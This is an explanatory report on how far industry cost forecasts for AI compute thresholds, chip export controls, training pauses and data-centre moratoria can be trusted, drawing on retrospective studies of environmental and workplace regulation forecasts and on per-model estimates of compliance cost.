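# Industry cost forecasts for limits on AI computing and training runs, compared with outcomes under other technology controls

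## Limits on computing and training runs, and the kinds of cost they impose

Developers of artificial intelligence build their most capable systems by running very large calculations on specialised chips, and since 2023 several governments have written rules based on the size of those calculations. Some rules impose duties on developers who run large calculations. Others restrict who may buy the chips, and a few proposals would stop the largest calculations. When a government proposes such a rule, the companies it would affect and their trade associations predict what it will cost. Legislators then have to decide how much to trust those predictions before anyone can check them.

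A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model or a major new version of it. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Several American laws use 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 20,000 such chips at full speed would need about two months.

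Computation, or "compute", became a target for regulation because it correlates with capability. Between 2010 and 2024, developers increased the compute used for leading models four- to fivefold every year, and the models improved. The law-journal article adds practical reasons for regulating compute. Training a leading model requires a great deal of it, and a developer can estimate the amount beforehand and an inspector can verify it afterwards. The expense also keeps universities and small firms well below any threshold set at the frontier.

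Training compute has weaknesses as a measure that affect cost forecasts. Better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months, so a fixed number of FLOP produces more capability each year. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, while the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Forecasters who count differently will disagree about how many models a rule covers, even if they agree on the cost per model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and urged legislators to provide a way of revising them.

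### Four kinds of restriction

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that developers may exceed, but above which legal duties apply. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and regularly sending risk summaries to the state. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and also in force, has its own threshold. New York's law also uses 10^26 FLOP and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 that also requires an annual independent audit, starting in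 2028 according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

Export controls forbid the sale of a technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres elsewhere. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold for the new controls as 12 million on a measure of total chip performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that this is the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Three stricter bills were still proposals in early December, though Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs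 on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill.

Training limits go further than thresholds because they forbid, delay or place conditions on training runs above a set size or capability. In December 2026, all such limits in the United States were proposals. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive has suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump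 in September is voluntary.

Governments can also limit the data centres and electricity used for AI computing. In July 2026, New York stopped issuing permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The governor's office expects the halt to last up to a year, but the order has no end date, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar freeze, and other states have bills pending. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). These efforts are mostly motivated by concerns about power bills, water and noise, but they can affect developers much as a compute limit would, because training runs need data centres.

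### What a rule can cost

Compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, tests, audits and paperwork to meet a rule. It is the easiest cost to estimate, because most of it is salaries and invoices. Threshold duties impose mainly this kind of cost.

Delay cost is the money a firm loses because equipment stands idle or a product arrives later. A pause imposes this cost directly, and licensing also imposes it, though less visibly. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that the timing of approvals under the November rule can disrupt deployment schedules and undermine the revenue assumptions behind a loan. The loss depends heavily on whether the firm can use the idle chips for other work.

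Lost sales are sales that the rule forbids or that a buyer takes elsewhere. Confusing them with delays is a common source of double counting. When a licence arrives three months late, the seller suffers a delay if the customer waits, but loses the sale if the customer buys from someone else. A forecast that counts the same transaction as both is too high.

The last cost is the value of products never built. A limit that stops a training run also stops whatever people would have done with the model. Part of that value would have gone to the developer as profit and the rest to users, who often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Firms have no record of this lost value, so estimates depend on guesses about what the model could have done and whether a smaller one would have served nearly as well. The same assessment should count avoiding any harm the model might have done as a benefit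 of the limit, but industry cost forecasts normally leave this out.

A cost to a firm is not always a cost to society. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argues that export controls give Huawei, its Chinese competitor, a protected home market. This is its best-known argument against the controls, and the Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls it the strongest one that advocates of controls still have to answer. Suppose Nvidia would have sold a chip in that market for $100 that cost it $40 to make, but a rule blocks the sale and the buyer pays Huawei $100 for a chip that costs $70 to make. Nvidia loses $100 of revenue and $60 of profit, but Huawei gains $30 of profit. The total cost is $30, plus whatever the buyer loses by having a worse chip.

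The loss from the same event can therefore be put at $100, $60 or $30, depending on whose losses the forecaster counts and whether they use revenue in place of profit. The US government will not treat Huawei's $30 as a gain, and may well count Huawei's growth as a further harm. Whether it is one is a legitimate question of strategy, but adding up Nvidia's lost revenue does not answer it.

### Who makes the forecasts

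Developers, chip makers, data-centre operators and their trade associations make most of the cost forecasts, and government agencies make some. The forecasts take several forms, which differ in how much they reveal and in what the forecaster risks by being wrong.

Industry forecasts appear most often in letters and public statements. American agencies invite written comments on their rules, and comments on the November chip rule are open until 19 January 2027. Many of these forecasts contain no number. When Illinois debated its audit requirement, the trade association TechNet objected that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). That prediction may be correct, but it includes no figure that could later be compared with actual costs.

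The forecasts about New York's halt are a little more specific. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that the measure would push investment out of the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* quotes two others on where that investment would go. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that construction could move overseas, while Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, expected it to move to states with friendlier rules. These costs are very different, because if Jha is right, New York loses investment but the United States as a whole loses little.

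The commentary in National Law Review on the November ballots suggests that where new capacity becomes harder to build, owners of existing data centres face less competition and may charge higher rents to their tenants, including AI developers. An operator that opposes limits would therefore not necessarily lose money from them.

Industry associations produce cost figures by asking their members what they expect to spend and scaling the answers up to the whole industry. The members who reply are often those with the most at stake, and they know what the survey is for. Analysts then put these figures, or their own, into economic models to estimate the effects on prices, output or jobs, usually with an assumption about how easily buyers and sellers can switch to alternatives. Agencies use similar methods in the impact analyses they publish with major rules, and they often have to rely on firms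 to report their own internal costs.

Companies have more reason to be careful in securities filings and earnings calls than in letters to regulators, because misleading investors can get them sued. But the figures they give investors are not necessarily neutral. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet Eastland notes that the company took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Forecasting zero avoids disappointing investors, but it would be a poor measure of what export controls cost the company.

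### Measuring a forecast against the outcome

To score a forecast, an analyst needs to know what the rule cost, and that means knowing what firms would have done without it. This is the baseline. The forecast ratio is then the cost forecast before the rule divided by the cost measured afterwards:

forecast ratio = forecast cost ÷ (actual spending − baseline spending)

Suppose a developer predicts that an audit law will cost it $12 million a year. After the law takes effect, it spends $9 million a year on audits and safety tests, but it would have spent $5 million without the law. The law therefore costs it $4 million a year, and the forecast was three times the actual cost, a forecast ratio of 3. An analyst who forgot the $5 million baseline would divide 12 by 9 and report a ratio of 1.3, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. If the developer's $12 million included the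 $5 million of existing work, that amount has to be subtracted from the forecast too, which leaves a predicted cost of $7 million and a ratio of 1.75.

A ratio below 1 means that the forecast was too low. An ordinary average of these ratios can make forecasts look too high overall when they are not. If one forecast is four times too high and another is four times too low, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.

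In cost forecasts for compute limits, the baseline is often the most disputable number, partly because it keeps changing. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the September accord included voluntary checks by internal and external auditors, so a signatory that keeps its word already bears part of the cost of a mandatory audit. Export controls raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, and that none of them had shipped. A forecast of a new ban's cost would therefore include nearly 880,000 lost chip sales if its baseline were approvals, but none if its baseline were shipments up to that date.

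Some forecasts cannot be tested because the measures they covered were never enforced. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and limits by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally removed it in November 2026 without having enforced it, so forecasts of its effect on chip sales cannot be compared with an outcome. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier threshold bill, in 2024, so neither its opponents nor its supporters can claim that events proved them right about its cost.

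This probably distorts the record as well. If alarming forecasts help to defeat rules, the rules that take effect, and whose costs can be measured, are disproportionately those with milder forecasts. We cannot tell from these rules whether the forecasts for the defeated ones were the worst exaggerations or the most accurate warnings.

Amendments cause a lesser version of the problem. New York's governor signed a bill that defined covered developers by their spending on compute, on the understanding that legislators would substitute the $500 million revenue test and reduce the penalties. No developer will have to obey the earlier text, so comparing a forecast of its cost with the cost of the final law would make the forecast look less accurate than it was.

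The remaining obstacle to measuring costs is that the rules are so new. In December 2026, California's law was eleven months old, the remote-access rule was less than three weeks old, and the Illinois audits were more than a year away. Measured costs therefore have to come mainly from older technologies, for which analysts have compared forecasts with outcomes for decades.

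## How past cost forecasts compared with outcomes

Retrospective studies, which compare a rule's forecast cost with its measured cost, are rare. Hahn and Tetlock, quoted in *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, complain that most agencies take little interest in them and that academics may choose the rules that promise a publishable finding. Existing studies mostly cover American rules on pollution and workplace safety, and most test forecasts made by government agencies, so there is less evidence on industry's own forecasts.

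### Agency forecasts

For *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts, but found only 25 rules with both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by someone outside the agency. They called a forecast accurate if the later cost fell within the forecast's error bounds, or within 25 percent of a forecast given as a single number. By that test, the agencies overestimated total cost for 12 rules, got it about right for 5 and underestimated it for 2. The data on the other 6 were inconclusive. The abstract gives 6 underestimates, but the results table shows that this count is for cost per unit. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), an enlarged version with the same title, covers 28 rules and finds that agencies overestimated total cost for 14 and underestimated it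 for 3.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises three later reviews that allow a similar count. The White House's Office of Management and Budget published one in 2005. In 2006, a team working for the British environment ministry applied the same 25 percent test, and another team examined European Union directives.

| Review | Rules compared | Forecast too high | About right or undetermined | Forecast too low |
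|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 | 25 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British review, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union review, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Overestimates are more common in every row, but the rows are not independent. The budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues, and its larger sample has the most even split between overestimates and underestimates. Dutch forecasts were more accurate than any of these. Officials put the total cost of eight parts of a national environmental plan at just over €12 billion, which was 13 percent above the outcome.

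All these counts cover direct compliance costs, such as equipment and running expenses. Harrington and colleagues list what agencies normally leave out, including managers' diverted attention, disrupted production and the innovation that firms give up. They cite economic models in which these indirect effects raise the long-run cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct spending, though nobody has tested those models against outcomes. The record is therefore a better guide to the cost of audits and safety tests than to the value lost when limits prevent an AI model from being trained.

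### Cost per unit and number of units

A rule's total cost is the cost per unit multiplied by the number of units. The unit may be a ton of pollution removed, a car or an acre of crops. For a compute threshold, it would be a covered model or developer. A forecaster can get either number wrong, and if both are wrong, the errors can cancel out.

Harrington and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary rule for 100 factories, each of which the agency believes emits 100 units of pollution a day. The rule requires each factory to cut its emissions to 25 units, which the agency expects to cost $200,000 per factory. The forecast is then $20 million to remove 7,500 units, or about $2,700 per unit. Suppose each factory does spend $200,000 but was emitting only 50 units to begin with. The total cost is $20 million, as forecast, but the factories have removed only 2,500 units, at $8,000 each, so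 the forecast of unit cost was too low by a factor of three.

When Harrington and colleagues separated unit costs from total costs, they found that most of the apparent bias in federal forecasts was in the totals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had overestimated unit costs for three rules, underestimated them for four and got them right for four. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had overestimated them for three rules, underestimated them for two and got them right for three. Both agencies overestimated total costs largely because they expected their rules to achieve more than they did. OSHA overestimated the reduction in workers' exposure for five of eight rules and underestimated it for none.

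Costs sometimes fell below forecasts because there was less to clean up than regulators had assumed. Before its 1972 asbestos rule, for example, OSHA overestimated workers' exposure to asbestos. In other cases firms saved money by not complying. Steel companies spent far less than forecast on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply, even though the agency had underestimated the cost per unit of actual reductions. Low spending due to noncompliance is weak evidence of what compliance costs, and the public also gets less protection than the agency promised.

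Agencies consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives (tradable permits or charges). Eight of the 25 rules used these incentives. Agencies overestimated the cost of seven, and may have overestimated the cost of the eighth, which reduced lead in petrol.

The likely reason is flexibility. An agency forecasts the cost of an ordinary pollution rule by pricing a known technology, and many firms then install something similar. With tradable permits, firms that can reduce pollution cheaply do more than their share and sell their spare permits to firms that would find it expensive. The reductions happen wherever they are cheapest, sometimes by methods the analyst had not considered, as happened with sulphur dioxide from power plants. With a charge, the government sets the price, so any forecasting error is in how much people change their behaviour. When Singapore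 introduced a fee in 1975 for driving into its business district in the morning, planners expected traffic to fall by 25 to 30 percent. It fell by between a third and a half, so drivers evidently found it easier to change their habits than planners had assumed.

This finding should be read with caution because incentive rules are a tiny fraction of regulation but almost a third of the sample. Harrington and colleagues suggest this is because permit prices make costs easy to observe and because economists like to study a policy they invented. The type of rule is also hard to separate from the type of agency. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs for six of their seven rules, but four of those six were incentive rules. There are too few cases to tell whether the overestimates came from the flexibility of the rules or from less experienced forecasters.

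### Why the forecasts missed

Later researchers have focused more on why forecasts differed from outcomes than on how often they did. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. The studies are spread unevenly, with eleven on sulphur dioxide permit trading and only one each for eight of the rules. Few measured a rule's total cost, but many recorded how firms complied. For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied differently from what the EPA had expected.

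The most common error was a wrong baseline, found for eight rules, followed by underestimated innovation, found for six. For four rules, the EPA relied on engineering estimates that left out how firms would change their behaviour, and for three it ignored the structure of the industry. Fraas and colleagues also found cases where the agency neglected a rule's flexibility provisions or transition costs, cases where the rule changed after the analysis, and differences that the original researchers could not explain.

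The EPA's forecast for its locomotive rule missed a change in behaviour. The agency expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives to the new standard within ten years, but they rebuilt only 6 percent of the engines, perhaps because they preferred to accept higher running costs. The forecast for carmakers' paint shops missed the effect of industry structure. The EPA expected most plants to install equipment to clean their exhaust air. Instead, companies negotiated with their paint suppliers for cleaner paints that all their plants could use, which spread the cost over many plants.

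A wrong baseline can make a cost forecast too low as well as too high. Before the 2010 renewable-fuel rule, the EPA used a single price projection in which petrol cost nearly twice as much per gallon as ethanol in 2022, so it predicted large savings from using more ethanol. The two prices stayed close together, which removed the basis for those savings.

Baselines also make it hard to establish what a rule actually cost. According to Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), the EPA now believes that it overestimated the cost of its mercury rule for power plants by billions of dollars, but cannot be sure. Many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, but natural gas prices were plunging at the same time, so the agency cannot easily say how many would have closed anyway.

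Harrington and colleagues add two procedural explanations. First, agencies sometimes deliberately estimate the maximum cost, because a low figure could embarrass them or help a company that challenges the rule in court. Second, serious underestimates are more likely to be corrected than overestimates, because firms complain when their costs are underestimated and nobody has the same interest in pointing out an overestimate. Many of the worst underestimates have therefore been corrected by the time an agency publishes its final forecast. Fraas and colleagues could not test such explanations with the studies they had.

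### Rules that changed after the forecast

Other rules have also become milder before taking effect, as New York's AI law did. Harrington and colleagues cite a study by Morgenstern and Landy of twelve rules, all of which underwent cost-saving changes during development. Agencies make some changes only days before publication, without involving their economists. Based on anecdotal evidence, Harrington and colleagues think many of these changes are never included in the official cost estimates, which makes the estimates too high.

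Rules can keep changing after they are adopted. Fraas and colleagues identify later changes as a source of error for four of their 13 rules, including the EPA's 1992 programme of vehicle emissions inspections. The agency had analysed a nationwide programme for 56 million vehicles, but by 1999 only four states had introduced it. Dividing the national forecast by spending in those four states would give a very large ratio that had little to do with the cost of inspecting a car. Changes can also make a rule stricter, as when governments moved from reducing CFCs to eliminating them.

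The largest disputed forecasts of this kind concern REACH, the European Union's 2006 chemicals law, which requires manufacturers and importers to provide safety data for the substances they sell. ChemSec's *Cry Wolf* (2015) collects the industry forecasts. A study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, commissioned by the Federation of German Industries, predicted that the original plan would eliminate up to 2.35 million German jobs and reduce German GDP by 6.4 percent. For a later draft, it predicted losses of 1.74 million jobs and 4.7 percent of GDP. The adopted law exempts polymers and requires less data on substances made in small quantities. A 2012 evaluation for the European Commission put the cost of registering chemicals at about 1 percent of firms' annual turnover and found no sizeable effect on consumer prices.

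The losses that Arthur D. Little predicted fell by about a quarter by the later draft, which suggests how much the weakening of the law had mattered up to that point. The later prediction, 4.7 percent of GDP, was still far out of proportion to the costs that the evaluation found. The final concessions could explain that gap only if they were worth much more than the earlier ones.

In other cases, rules were weakened so much that the forecast effects can't be compared with outcomes. The British pesticide industry expected a 2009 EU regulation to ban or restrict 15 percent of pesticides, and said this would reduce cereal yields by 20 to 30 percent. Almost no bans followed, and the number of approved pesticides rose from 250 to 400 between 2010 and 2014. ChemSec counts this as a false alarm. The industry was wrong about the number of bans, but its forecast of how they would affect yields remains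 untested.

Delay has a similar effect. If an industry protests that a rule would be ruinous and the agency postpones it for several years, engineers can use that time to find cheaper ways to comply. The rule then costs much less than the industry predicted. Harrington and colleagues point out that the forecast might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

### Whether the errors amount to bias

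Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that the usual evidence does not support the conclusion many readers draw from these studies, that agencies' forecasts are biased upwards and legislators should mark them down. A forecast is unbiased if it equals the probability-weighted average of the possible costs. Simpson argues that unbiased forecasts could still produce more overestimates than underestimates and an average ratio of forecast to actual cost above 1, as the studies commonly find.

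The first pattern can arise because total cost is the product of the cost per unit and the number of units. It becomes very large only when both are large, which is rare, and those rare cases pull the average above the median. Suppose each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. Their product averages 0.25 but falls below that about 60 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted the correct average would be too high in about six cases out of ten.

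The second pattern arises because an ordinary average of ratios exaggerates overestimates. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the agency forecasts 100. If the cost is 50, the ratio of forecast to outcome is 100 ÷ 50 = 2. If it is 150, the ratio is 100 ÷ 150 = 0.67. The two ratios average 1.33, so the forecasts look a third too high although they are right on average. The outcome is in the denominator, so a cost below the forecast raises the ratio by more than a cost equally far above the forecast lowers it. The distortion grows with the uncertainty. If the cost were equally likely to be 10 or 190, the ratios would be 10 and 0.53, and their average would be 5.3.

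The geometric mean reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, and is 1.15 in the example with 50 and 150. Dividing the sum of all forecasts by the sum of all outcomes would give the right answer of 1, but in a real sample a few very expensive rules would determine the result.

Simpson instead fitted a line to pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

measured cost = a + b × forecast cost + error

If forecasts are unbiased, a should be 0 and b should be 1. If agencies habitually predicted twice the true cost, b would be about 0.5. He found only 18 usable pairs: eight from the Netherlands, six from the United States, three from Britain and one from Canada. Seven of them came from the 28 rules studied by Harrington and colleagues, because he could not find comparable figures for total cost for most of the others. He estimated b at 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and a was close to zero. He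 could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

The test makes it unlikely that these agencies routinely doubled their estimates, but it could easily have missed a smaller bias. With that standard error, b could plausibly be anything from about 0.77 to 1.13, and 0.77 would mean forecasts that were 30 percent too high. The sample, which Simpson himself calls a convenience sample, may also make forecasts look more accurate than they typically were, since nearly half of it comes from the unusually accurate Dutch plan.

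He considers inaccuracy a more important finding than the lack of proven bias. The ratios of forecast to actual cost in his sample ranged from 0.207 to 11.2. At those extremes, a rule forecast to cost $10 million would actually cost $48 million or $0.9 million. Multiplying every forecast by the same correction factor would not narrow that range.

### Forecasts made by industry

Firms that expect to pay for a rule have a motive to exaggerate its cost, but they can also overestimate it honestly. Harrington and colleagues describe a company analyst who must estimate the cost of a proposed rule and uses the price of equipment already on the market. Clever engineering might greatly reduce that cost, but few firms will pay for it while the rule may still change or fail.

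The most useful comparison is Anderson and Sherwood's *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (2002), published by SAE, a society of automotive engineers. It compares forecasts by the EPA and others with the price changes that followed. By Simpson's count, it covers six rules on fuel and eleven on vehicle emissions. All the forecasters tended to overestimate price increases, and the EPA's errors were the smallest. Comparing forecasters on the same group of rules is much fairer than comparing industry's worst cases with an agency's average ones. However, prices are an imperfect measure of cost because a carmaker can accept a lower profit or charge more for other models.

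In a 1980 study for the EPA, the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett also found that industry had overestimated capital spending for four of five rules, while the EPA had done so for three. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

Two better-known collections show more overestimation, but neither is a representative sample. The first is in *Falling Prices* (Hodges 1997), published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. It covers twelve rules. The forecast exceeded the later figure for all twelve, and was more than double it for eleven. Lopsided costs can hardly explain this, because if unbiased forecasts come out too high 60 percent of the time, the chance of twelve in a row is about 1 in 460.

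The choice and treatment of cases could explain some of it. Hodges and Goodstein wrote in The American Prospect that the collection included every case they had found in which researchers had calculated actual costs. But Harrington and colleagues object that some of the "actual" figures are only later forecasts. For example, the EPA's estimate for controlling air pollution from coke ovens fell from about $4 billion in 1987 to between $250 million and $400 million in 1991, before anyone had complied. They also object that the collection neglects baselines. It counts the forecast for OSHA's earlier coke-oven standard as more than five times the actual cost, although much of the low spending was due to firms not fully complying.

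Most of the forecasts in The American Prospect's account of the collection came from agencies or their consultants. Simpson describes the collection as a study of industry's forecasts, and that reading is probably part of why it is well known. Only three of the cases have a cost figure from industry. One concerns the price of sulphur dioxide permits. In another, chemical companies predicted that controlling benzene would cost $350,000 per plant, then switched to other substances and avoided almost all of the expense. In the third, carmakers said in 1993 that limits on CFCs in air conditioning would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, and a 1997 estimate put the cost at $40 to $400.

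The second collection, *Cry wolf* (2004), deals more directly with industry. ChemSec, an environmental organisation that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, published the first edition during the fight over REACH, with support from the conservation group WWF. *Cry wolf* draws on a 1999 report by the Stockholm Environment Institute and repeats cases from Goodstein and Hodges, so it does not independently confirm their findings. ChemSec chose its cases as examples of exaggeration, so it would have left out any forecasts that industry got right.

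Some of its comparisons are also less exact than they look. European carmakers predicted that catalytic converters would cost £400 to £600 per vehicle, and manufacturers later sold them to retailers for £30 to £50. That suggests the forecast was more than 10 times the actual cost. But ChemSec acknowledges that it had no figures for some other costs, so the true ratio must be lower.

Its case on German power stations is more informative because it includes an agency's forecast. The power companies' association warned that limits on sulphur and nitrogen oxides would cost twice as much as the federal environment agency had estimated. The agency's estimate proved reasonably accurate. In the dispute over low-sulphur fuel, carmakers wanted cleaner fuel for more efficient engines. They challenged the oil companies' forecasts with evidence from Sweden and Finland, which had already tightened their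 standards. Arthur D. Little, which had predicted a cost of €75 billion to €80 billion, then concluded that it had overestimated costs by up to 55 percent.

Business groups publish retrospective studies too. NADA, the American car dealers' association, found that emission rules for heavy trucks cost two to five times what the EPA had estimated. It released the result while opposing new fuel-economy standards, so its choice of case deserves as much suspicion as ChemSec's.

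### Three figures for one rule

The American requirement for a third brake light, mounted high in the centre of a car's rear, is one of the few rules for which an industry forecast, an agency forecast and a later measurement can be compared. According to *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration expected the light to cost roughly $4 to $7 per car, while industry's estimates went as high as $17.

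Harrington and colleagues mention in a footnote that the actual cost was about double the agency's forecast. Doubling the agency's range puts the actual cost at about $8 to $14. The ratio of forecast to actual cost was therefore about 0.5 for the agency and between 1.2 and 2 for industry's highest figure. That figure was too high, but it was proportionally at least as close to the actual cost as the agency's forecast was.

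GAO also found that carmakers preferred to argue about whether a standard was technically possible, because they did not want to be seen opposing safety or cleaner air because of cost. When they did give a cost, it was usually higher than the agency's. Harrington and colleagues studied environmental and workplace rules, so their count does not include the underestimate for the brake light.

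## The fixed cost of duties above a compute threshold

Most of what a compute threshold costs developers is compliance work, and forecasters usually estimate it like this:

added cost = (models covered × hours or tests per model × price of each) − baseline spending

When a duty applies to a whole company, such as publishing a safety framework, the total cost depends on the number of developers rather than the number of models. Forecasters of pollution rules often misjudged the number of units and the baseline, and both are hard to estimate for AI.

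### A European estimate per model

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft AI Act, the strictest version still under negotiation in December 2023. The article would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them for risks with the help of independent experts, document them and run a quality management system. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, used the estimate to argue for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

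| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal tests (€m) | External tests (€m) | Documents and quality system (€m) | Total (€m) | Investment in the model (€m) | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 61 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 234 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.41 | 1,993 | 0.07% |

For the internal tests, The Future Society assumed five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. External evaluators would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, plus a flat fee of €30,000, and the developer's staff would spend time helping them. The chance of failing and needing a second evaluation would be 10 percent for a model of 10^24 FLOP and 90 percent for a model of 10^26 FLOP, and each evaluation of the larger model would take three months instead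 of one. The last component comes from the European Commission's 2021 assessment of the Act and is the same for every model.

The total cost of these duties rises by only about 70 percent while compute rises a hundredfold, so it makes sense to treat that cost as roughly fixed per model.

The compliance shares are less reliable than the euro amounts because they depend on a broad definition of investment. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips, such as 25,000 chips at $12,500 each for OpenAI's GPT-4. It reasoned that leading developers have to buy their chips because cloud providers often cannot rent them enough at once. But a developer can use the same chips for the next model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of training with 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million in 2023, less than a twentieth of The Future Society's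 figure. At that cost, the compliance share for the largest model would be about 1.5 percent instead of 0.07 percent.

The share for small models is also doubtful because The Future Society gave every model the same labour cost of €41 million, based on half of OpenAI's spending on staff in 2022. That cost makes up two-thirds of the investment in a 10^24 model. For a start-up with a tenth of that labour cost, compliance would be 3.5 percent of investment.

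The estimate leaves out the computing power needed to run the tests and the income a developer loses while it waits for the result. If a model fails, the estimate counts only the cost of a second evaluation, not the engineering work of repairing the model. The Future Society also did not price Article 28b's duties on data governance and on summarising copyrighted training data. It did set a careful baseline by excluding the safety testing that leading developers were already doing.

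Legislators did not adopt Article 28b in that form. The final Act presumes that a model needs the stricter duties only if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast cannot be compared with an actual outcome.

### American estimates in hours

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report to it every quarter if they trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP or owned very large computing clusters. It expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, divided the 5,000 hours by 15 companies and got 333 hours per company, the lowest average the range allows. If only five companies had qualified, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

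The department gave no dollar figure. At about $100 an hour, a typical lawyer's wage in California's official estimates, 333 hours would cost about $33,000. That covers only completing the survey, so any testing or record-keeping a company needed before it could answer would cost extra.

Three trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who predicted a cost to companies of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Those figures equal 5,000 hours at $114 and $163.10 an hour. The most likely explanation is that Wan took the government's total for the whole industry and priced it at professional rates. If so, the prediction doesn't contradict the official estimate, and 15 companies sharing that cost would have paid $38,000 to $54,000 each under the rule, which never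 took effect.

Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes deserve little trust. Rinehart notes that Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of these estimates in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart's own experiment concerned a different kind of rule, California's planned requirement that businesses assess the risks of processing personal information. The state's economists had estimated, after talking to people in industry, that the first assessment would take 120 hours. Rinehart asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. The estimates from Claude and Grok were 400 to 580 hours, and those from ChatGPT were 90 to 250. For later years, the official estimate was 18 to 36 hours. The models' estimates were all higher, at 40 to 150 hours for ChatGPT and 150 to 240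 for the other two.

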